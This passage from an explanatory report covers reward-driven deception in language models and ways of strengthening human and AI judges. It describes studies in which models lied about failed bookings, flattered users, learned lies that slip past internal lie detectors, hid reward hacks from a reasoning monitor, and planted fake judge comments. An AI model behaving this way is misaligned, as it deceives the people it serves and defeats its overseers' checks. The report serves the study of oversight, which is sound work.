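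Behaviour this selective is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with that share of susceptible users. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

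In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error that the user could not see. The original model usually reported the error. After training on user feedback, it often claimed the booking had succeeded. This earned a thumbs-up at the time, although a real customer would eventually find out. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

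The filtered model misled users more often than the original did, and in ways that were harder to recognise than a plain lie.

These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it does. No real users took part, and the descriptions of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting still persisted when Williams and colleagues removed those hints. The harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters.

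### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, something similar happened in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company released in ChatGPT on April 25 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

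OpenAI attributed this partly to a reward the update had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that its changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is the company's own diagnosis, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish how much of the change came from the ratings. It also doesn't measure whether the model made more false statements. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a kind of falsity, but praise and encouragement often contain no checkable claim.

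Unlike the steering in the booking experiment, the flattery was easy to see, and users complained about it publicly within days. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, some of OpenAI's testers had reported before the release that the model seemed slightly "off". But the company's automated evaluations had not caught the problem, and the update had done well in A/B tests, which compare how users react to the old and new versions. Those good results persuaded OpenAI to go ahead, but they were not a held-out check, because the training had rewarded much the same reactions.

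## When a detector in training produces honesty and when it produces concealment

If raters can't recognise a model's false statements, developers can give them an automatic lie detector. Some detectors read the model's internal activity, which can reveal lies that the wording doesn't. But once a detector influences training, it selects against whatever the detector flags. The model may stop lying (correction) or switch to lies that the detector misses (cue loss).

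In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) produced both honesty and concealment in the same controlled setting. The outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught, the training method and the KL penalty.

### The experiment

Cundy and Gleave used language models to generate roughly 65,000 examples, each containing background facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it, so the model always has the information it needs to answer truthfully.

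The detector is a simple classifier that reads activity in the middle layer of a language model at the end of a reply. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, which they did not use in the rest of the experiment. It estimates the probability that each reply is a lie and flags replies that score above a threshold. When they set the threshold to flag 0.1% of truthful replies, the detector caught about 68% of lies. At 1%, it caught about 91%, and catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful replies.

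The raters were simulated. The scheme assumes that most raters are cheap and prefer a lie they don't recognise, while a few expensive ones recognise every lie. Flagged replies go to the expensive raters, who clear the false alarms. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, the truth earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. Under the standard RLHF formula, the simulated rater prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

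This assumption about raters is pessimistic. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted most wrong answers after RLHF, but accepting a wrong answer doesn't mean preferring it to a right one.

A reward model was then trained on the simulated choices, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained either on the reward model's scores or directly on the choices. The detector had no other role in training. It used the internal activity of the original Llama rather than that of the model in training, so its result could change only if the text changed. As a held-out check, GPT-4o judged whether the final model's replies were deceptive, matching human labels 91% of the time.

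### On-policy and off-policy training

In on-policy training, a model learns from replies it has just written. For each prompt, Cundy and Gleave's model wrote eight replies, the reward model scored them, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then wrote the next replies, so it could build on what had scored well.

In off-policy training, a model learns from replies it did not generate. Here, the model learned from the dataset's fixed pairs of replies through direct preference optimization (DPO).

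Three of the trained models show the range of results.

| Training | Lies caught by the detector | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, deception rose abruptly to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 75%. The exact turning point is uncertain because other passages in the paper put it nearer 70% or 60%. With off-policy training, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose only gradually as the detector got worse.

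The original Llama gave deceptive replies to 22% of the prompts, mostly where the background described someone forcing the assistant to lie or where the lie was harmless, so the worst off-policy models were about as deceptive as the model Cundy and Gleave started with. Off-policy training did more to keep the model from becoming more deceptive than to make it honest.

The fixed pairs help explain why. If the detector catches a share t of the lies, a lie wins 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t of the comparisons, so truth wins most of them when t is above about 38%. At a detection rate of 70%, lies win only 30%. A model trained on these pairs can learn that truth usually wins, but it sees only one lie per question and has little chance to learn which lies escape detection. The on-policy model could try several replies to the same question and get a score for each.

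Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap mainly to this difference in exploration. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the two methods also use different training formulas and only the on-policy one uses a reward model.

### When lying pays

The reward values imply a break-even point. This is a calculation from those values, not an experimental result. If the detector caught every kind of lie at the same rate t, the average reward for lying would be

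2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying would earn more on average only if the detection rate t were below one third. At a detection rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1, yet on-policy training at about that rate still produced models that lied most of the time.

The calculation fails because some lies are easier to catch than others. Suppose the dataset contains four equally common kinds of lie, and the detector catches all of the first three and none of the fourth. Its detection rate is 75%, and the average lie earns much less than the truth. But every lie of the fourth kind earns 2. On-policy training makes that kind more common, so the detection rate measured on the original lies no longer applies. Lying can earn more than honesty whenever the model can find a kind of lie that the detector catches less than a third of the time.

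A harsher penalty would not solve this. If the penalty for a detected lie were 10 points instead of 1, the break-even detection rate would drop from one third to one twelfth, but an undetected lie would still earn 2 points. The incentive disappears only if undetected lies earn no more than the truth.

Random spot checks differ from a detector because the wording of a reply doesn't affect the chance that an expensive rater will check it, so the one-third rule applies directly. Cundy and Gleave compare the two approaches on 120,000 replies, 10% of them lies, with a detector trained on only 300 examples. The detector approach needs 18,000 expensive checks and catches 80% of the lies. The same number of random checks would catch 15%, so lying would earn more reward on average than honesty.

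When half of the replies are lies, as in the main experiment, the detector scheme needs 54,600 expensive checks if the detector catches 80% of lies. The same number of random checks would catch about 45% of lies, which is enough to remove the incentive to lie. The detector's advantage is therefore greatest when lies are rare, provided that training doesn't shift the model towards lies the detector misses.

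### Why accurate detectors produced honest models

As Cundy and Gleave point out, a detector that catches 95% of lies still misses some, and those get a reward of 2, so telling lies that escape detection remains the highest-reward behaviour. Their on-policy models still became honest at high detection rates, probably because the reward model was trained on too few missed lies to learn what distinguished them. Of the 58,500 lies in the preference data, the detector misses about 17,500 at a detection rate of 70%, but only about 2,900 at 95%.

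A second reward model supports this explanation. Cundy and Gleave trained it on the exact reward of each reply, which made it better at distinguishing detected lies from undetected ones. With this model, on-policy training produced honesty only at detection rates above about 75%, against about 60% with the ordinary reward model in the same comparison. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models delayed over-optimisation because they predicted the judge more accurately. Here, more accurate prediction raised the detection rate needed for honesty, because the simulated judge preferred undetected lies.

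This explanation may be incomplete. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the second reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while deception rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that better recognition alone could cause so large a jump. But if training settles on whichever kind of reply scores highest, a small change in the scores can change which kind that is, and with it most of the model's behaviour.

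The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. At a detection rate of about 70%, weak penalties (β below 0.05) led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, while deception approached zero as the penalty increased. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty's strength made much less difference, and it had no clear effect on off-policy training.

The formula used earlier for sycophancy suggests why changes in β can have such large effects. If an undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, a kind of lie that the starting model tells once for every 1,000 truthful replies would outnumber truthful replies with β at 0.1 but remain a minority with β at 0.2.

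The penalty favours honesty only because the starting model was mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models could use penalties this strong, since reasoning models are now trained with weaker and weaker ones.

It is unclear how larger models would behave. Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size, though all three were mostly honest at detection rates above 90%. Detectors improve with model size. Their AUC, the chance that they rank a random lie above a random truthful reply, rose from 0.981 for the smallest model to 0.995 for one with 70 billion parameters. But larger reward models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

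### Lies that pass the threshold but still look suspicious

Almost all of the lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold used in training, so the detector no longer flagged them at that setting. Many still scored much higher than truthful replies. A lower threshold would therefore catch more of the lies, but it would also raise more false alarms.

How many false alarms a stricter threshold raises depends on how common lies are. Suppose the threshold catches 90% of lies and flags 10% of truthful replies (hypothetical rates). Among 1,000 replies from a model that lies 93% of the time, it would catch 837 lies and raise 7 false alarms. If the model lies 15% of the time, like the off-policy one in the table, the threshold would catch 135 lies and raise 85 false alarms. The off-policy model's replies also had raised scores, and Cundy and Gleave warn that a stricter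 threshold would wrongly flag many of its truthful ones.

False alarms can also affect training if nobody reviews them. One version of the scheme made the detector's verdict final, so truthful replies it flagged also earned −1. With a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, this saved 48,600 expensive checks. Models were still mostly honest at detection rates between 80% and 90%. Above 90%, where false alarms became common, deception seemed to rise again. These results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive model at 95% accounts for some of the rise.

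Cundy and Gleave suggest that the detector's false alarms taught the reward model more about what gets flagged. A flagged reply may then be true, so training can reward replies for avoiding flags whether or not they are true. Making a detector stricter is safer when someone checks what it flags.

The exact rates probably won't carry over to other settings, because Cundy and Gleave used one dataset, in which half of the replies were lies, and their test questions resembled the training questions. Real lies may be rarer and less like the ones the detector learned from. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor kept out of training.

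### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to this reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

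The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in the LessWrong post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The penalty affected a small training run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
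| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have seen shortcut-related terms become less than half as frequent, although the solutions contained 26% more signs of shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

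In a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the loss of that wording, but weaker evidence that it caused more shortcuts, because the quoted passage doesn't give the shortcut rate in the comparison run. Training that rewards a shortcut can make it more common even without a penalty on the reasoning.

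The penalty was for a sign of the shortcut, which the model could remove while keeping the shortcut and its reward. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research describes a similar policy. In the reinforcement learning stage of his team's experiments, the reward depended only on outcomes, although an earlier stage of fine-tuning put some pressure on the reasoning.

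*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that including a monitor's assessment of agents' written reasoning in the reward could make the agents more capable and better behaved when optimisation was limited.

### Training on an internal signal of truth

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report that on-policy training on an internal signal did reduce false statements in Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

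Gemma wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled each factual claim as supported or not. Prasad and colleagues trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that scored well if they were readable and on topic.

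The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma, but the trained model alone accounts for only 10 of those percentage points.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Repairs inserted into an answer led to fewer false claims later in it | 35 |
| The repairs themselves removed false claims | 13 |

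The 58% figure also depended on sampling 32 repairs for each flagged claim and using the probes' scores to choose the best one. Without any training, the original Gemma made roughly 30% fewer false claims when it had the same monitoring and its repairs were inserted into its answers.

The 10-point reduction is still good evidence of correction, because Gemini, not the probes, measured it. The model also didn't improve by saying less, since it made 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. But Gemini had labelled the data for the probes, so a consistent error in its labels could affect both the training and the test. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

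At test time, the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained Gemma model's false claims. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a detection rate that low led to widespread deception. The rewards probably explain much of the difference. Cundy and Gleave's simulated raters gave extra reward for lies that escaped the detector, whereas Gemma got no extra reward for false claims that the probes missed. Prasad and colleagues rewarded Gemma for how well it repaired a claim after a probe had flagged it, and never trained it for or against the probes that did the flagging.

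When Gemma didn't know the right answer, it could also earn the reward honestly by retracting the claim. Of the false claims the probes caught in Gemma's answers, the trained model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%. A detector can recognise a falsehood without supplying the truth. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examines this gap in seven models by pushing their internal activity in the direction that a probe associates with factual statements. The probes' success at detecting falsehoods did not carry over to correcting them.

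Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training, so the model could not raise its reward by changing its own internal activity. This prevents one form of concealment, but it can't be enough by itself, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also ran on a frozen model and their on-policy models still learned to deceive.

Cundy and Gleave cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by using a probe for it in best-of-n selection. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so the model can't build up new ways of passing the probe from one round to the next.

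Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, the intended behaviour was easier for Gemma to learn than evading the probes. They accept that further optimisation could change this. They trained the model for 360 steps, and most of the drop in its own false claims had occurred by step 300.

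## Judges who can still tell

Developers can try to improve the human judges instead of adding a detector, by teaching them new cues, combining several verdicts, or giving each judge more information. These methods help only if false outputs still differ from true ones in some way that judges can learn to see or can look up.

### Teaching people new cues

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a five-minute lesson on ordinary adults and super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of face recognition. The lesson showed participants faults in six AI-generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Participants then judged ten practice faces and learned after each whether they were right. The main test used 80 real photographs and 80 faces from StyleGAN3,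 the successor to StyleGAN2.

Different people took the test with and without the lesson. The rates for real faces are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average d' and criterion.

| Group | Fakes flagged | Real faces flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults, no lesson | 31% | 46% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary adults, lesson | 51% | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 37% | 0.02 |
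| Super-recognisers, lesson | 64% | 36% | 0.74 |

Without the lesson, ordinary adults showed a clear reversal, much larger than the two-point difference for StyleGAN2 faces. Other untrained adults, asked to pick the fake from a pair, were right only 42% of the time, so a general tendency to answer "real" cannot explain the reversal. The lesson raised ordinary adults' accuracy only to chance. Super-recognisers who took it caught many more fakes without mistaking more real faces for fakes.

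People who took the lesson also spent about twice as long on each face, so some of the gain may come from taking more care.

Gray and colleagues tested only one generator, so their results don't show whether the skill carries over to newer ones. They cite two studies of morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces. Training worked when the photographs still had blurred hair and jawlines. It failed when researchers removed those faults and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin. Training on a particular fault probably helps only while generators still produce it. Forgetting may be less of a problem, since another study they cite found that training still helped after 20 days. Somoray, Miller and Holmes reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (2025) and found mixed results from attempts to improve detection.

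If trained judges choose which outputs to keep, they will remove the faults they have learned to see. The super-recognisers' natural advantage may last longer. They gained at least as much from the lesson as others did, which suggests they had not already been relying on the faults it taught. But they are rare. To qualify, they had to score two standard deviations above average on at least three tests, and if scores follow a bell curve, only about 2% of people would do so on any one test.

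### Pooling verdicts

*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) examines a year of posts on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members discuss whether images, videos and recordings are real. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer and challenges others to find it. After 12 hours, a bot posts a score that sums up the community's opinion.

On 285 of these challenges, the community was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "real". It flagged 80% of the AI items and 33% of the real ones, for a d' of about 1.3. Members leaned towards answering "AI", unlike most participants in laboratory studies. Over the year, the odds of flagging a real item rose by about 16% a month and the odds of flagging an AI item by about 14%, although the second trend fell just short of statistical significance. Overall accuracy did not clearly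 change, so members seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real from fake.

Taking a majority vote amplifies judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If 11 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75% of the time. If each is right 42% of the time, as in Gray and colleagues' pairs, the majority is right 29% of the time. On forum posts where three people gave explicit reasons, their majority was right 45% of the time, mostly because they called real items AI. On posts where four or more people gave reasons, the majority was right 85% of the time. Both figures rest on fewer than 30 posts, and items with obvious evidence may attract more comments.

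A group can also search more widely than one person. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons cited an outside source, such as the original upload, but 21% of the bot's summaries of discussions did. Part of that increase is expected because a summary covers many comments. If six comments each have a 4% chance of citing a source, there is a 22% chance that at least one does. But remarks about visible features were no more common in summaries than in comments, so the summaries probably over-represented sources. Selecting images for their appearance cannot remove evidence that lies outside the image.

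### Giving raters sources and critiques

Raters of AI answers can also look for outside evidence, and AI can help them find it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts an early finding by Saunders and colleagues (2022) that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. McAleese and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to write mathematical solutions that a weaker model could check, and people found those solutions easier to check too.

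In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help improve fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI checker with web search correctly judged about 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time.

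The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. On those 280 sentences, search results with word-for-word quotations were the only help that clearly improved raters' overall accuracy. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with the quotations).

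Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the checker was right. When the checker was wrong, raters who saw them did worse than raters with no help, and the overall benefit disappeared.

The best system used the AI checker's verdict when the checker was confident, and otherwise used the majority verdict of raters who were shown quotations. It was right 91.3% of the time. But in a later round, more practised raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing them the checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate.

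The software guaranteed that every quotation came from the page it cited, so the assistant could choose a misleading passage but could not invent one the way Wen and colleagues' model did after RLHF. Jain and colleagues also did not train the assistant to persuade raters, so the experiment doesn't show how well quotations would work if training rewarded persuasive ones.

Access to sources can also make people overconfident. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. In one study, participants became more confident in its long answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online. Extra viewing time helped people find flaws in images, but time spent looking for support can make people more confident in a wrong answer. In the other study, some participants first read arguments for both possible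 answers. This improved accuracy where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

### Debate between models

In a debate, a second model looks for counterarguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. In a comparison condition, the judge could question a single copy that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

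| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point gain for individual judges overstates how well debate led them to the truth. They started below 50%, so a debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by about nine points. With roughly 90 judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Guessing would have barely changed the accuracy of the judges with a single adviser, who started near 50%. The weighted votes are stronger evidence, because guessing is unlikely to produce 65.3%. Debate also did better than a single adviser in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where it raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9% while the adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

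Carro and colleagues also found that judgments made with high confidence after a debate were more often right. People were at least 85% confident in 28% of their judgments, and three-quarters of those were right, compared with 61% overall. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues tested a one-turn version of debate, in which raters saw two sets of AI reasoning that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters were no more accurate than raters without help.

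These debaters had not been trained to win, but Kenton and colleagues did train for this in the same mathematics experiment where a model without a critic learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer than they did without the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up as training continued.

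Without a critic, the solver had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Adding a critic largely stopped this, but training also rewards a critic for persuading the judge, whether or not its criticism is true. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic still invented quotations from the solution. When they showed the judge two solutions side by side without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster.

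### Feedback after the consequences

Raters don't have to predict whether advice will work if they can see the outcome first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, applied this idea to a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products and answers a customer's questions about them. They trained one version of the model on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulated purchase and its outcome. A larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings.

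Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two assistants. They scored benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacked what the customer needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
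| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

Customers' immediate satisfaction ratings were about the same for both assistants, even though one was much worse. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, while the other correctly said that none did.

The simulated outcome works as a check because it depends on the product's real features, whatever the assistant says about them. Such a check is easier to arrange for a shop with a table of features than for medical or career advice, whose effects may take years to appear. Some mistakes also have no visible outcome. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they had no new reason to mark down an assistant that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. This could become a problem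 if models learn to discourage purchases, much as Williams and colleagues' filtered model learned to discourage customers from travelling.

### Keeping a test of truth out of selection

All of these aids improve a judge whose verdicts then guide selection, so selection will favour outputs that exploit the mistakes the improved judge still makes. A held-out check, which is not used for selection, may also make mistakes, but training never rewards the model for exploiting them. A change in its results over time is therefore more likely to reflect a real change in the outputs, as the falling accuracy did when Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic.

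Developers can make a check less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose among training runs. Suppose they train 20 models that would all answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and test each on a different random set of 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the best of the 20 scores will be about 76% on average. On new questions, the model with that score would get about 70% right. Testing each model on 2,000 questions would lower the average best score to about 72%.

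More or newer questions reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove a blind spot in the check. If the experts who write the answer key share a misconception, choosing the best run favours models that repeat it. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, so choosing one of 20 runs can make any kind of run at most 20 times as common. If developers build on the winner and choose again, three rounds can raise that limit to 8,000 times. Selection still makes the check less reliable, but more slowly than training on its verdict on every answer, because each choice passes on far less information.

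Developers can slow this further by using one test to choose among runs and not running a second until they have chosen. If the chosen model fails the second test, they can investigate what the judges missed. Training new models until one passes would turn the second test into another selection step. Some loss of reliability is unavoidable, because a test is useful only if its results affect some decisions.

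### Measuring judges with planted errors

A held-out check shows whether outputs are true, but not whether people can still recognise the false ones. Threshold studies, which use flaws of graded size, suggest a way to track this in raters of AI answers during training:

1. Save the model at several points in training. These saved versions are called checkpoints.
2. Take correct answers from each checkpoint and plant one error in some of them, from obvious to subtle. In an answer about the Suez Canal, for example, the opening date could become 1769, 1859 or 1868 instead of 1869.
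3. Mix these with unaltered correct answers and with the checkpoint's own wrong answers, which the held-out check identifies.
4. Ask raters whether each answer is correct, one at a time and within a fixed time, without telling them which checkpoint it came from.
5. Plot the detection rate, the false alarm rate and d' for each checkpoint, with separate lines for the model's own errors and for each level of planted error.

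The planted errors show whether the model's style has made the same mistake harder to find, as tangled code might. The model's own errors show whether raters miss the mistakes it still makes. Raters' sensitivity to the model's own errors can also fall because training fixed the easy ones, so the results need to include the share of answers that are wrong.

If raters work in separate sessions as training proceeds, each session should also include the same set of reference answers. Otherwise the raters' improvement could hide the loss of cues to deception, as the jays' improvement hid the loss of visual cues in Bond and Kamil's study.

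In this hypothetical example, raters judge 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones from each checkpoint. The last row shows the results if raters had only become more lenient.

| Checkpoint | Wrong, flagged | Right, flagged | Approval | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.05 |
| Middle | 50% | 22% | 64% | 0.77 |
| End | 30% | 20% | 75% | 0.32 |
| End, with leniency only | 40% | 10% | 75% | 1.03 |

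Approval rises from 50% to 75%, although half of the answers are wrong throughout. The last two rows have the same approval and similar detection rates, so you need the false alarm rate to see that raters in one case can barely tell right from wrong. With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error of d' is about 0.19 at each checkpoint. The fall from start to end would be clear, but the fall from start to middle could be due to chance.

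Researchers have used several parts of this protocol. McAleese and colleagues had people insert bugs into AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an experiment that used faults planted in human-written code to study how reviewers read it. Zhou and colleagues had people judge images from three points in a generator's training, and Kenton and colleagues tracked an AI judge throughout training. The full protocol, with human raters, graded errors and successive checkpoints of a language model, is still a proposal.

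Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test of AI peer review that used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers. People who checked 50 of the contradictions rated 34% as not fitting coherently with the sentences around them. Detection rates for planted errors are therefore likely to overstate raters' ability to spot errors, which is another reason to include the model's own mistakes. At three minutes per answer, the limit in Wen and colleagues' reading task, rating the three checkpoints in the example would take a modest 30 hours.
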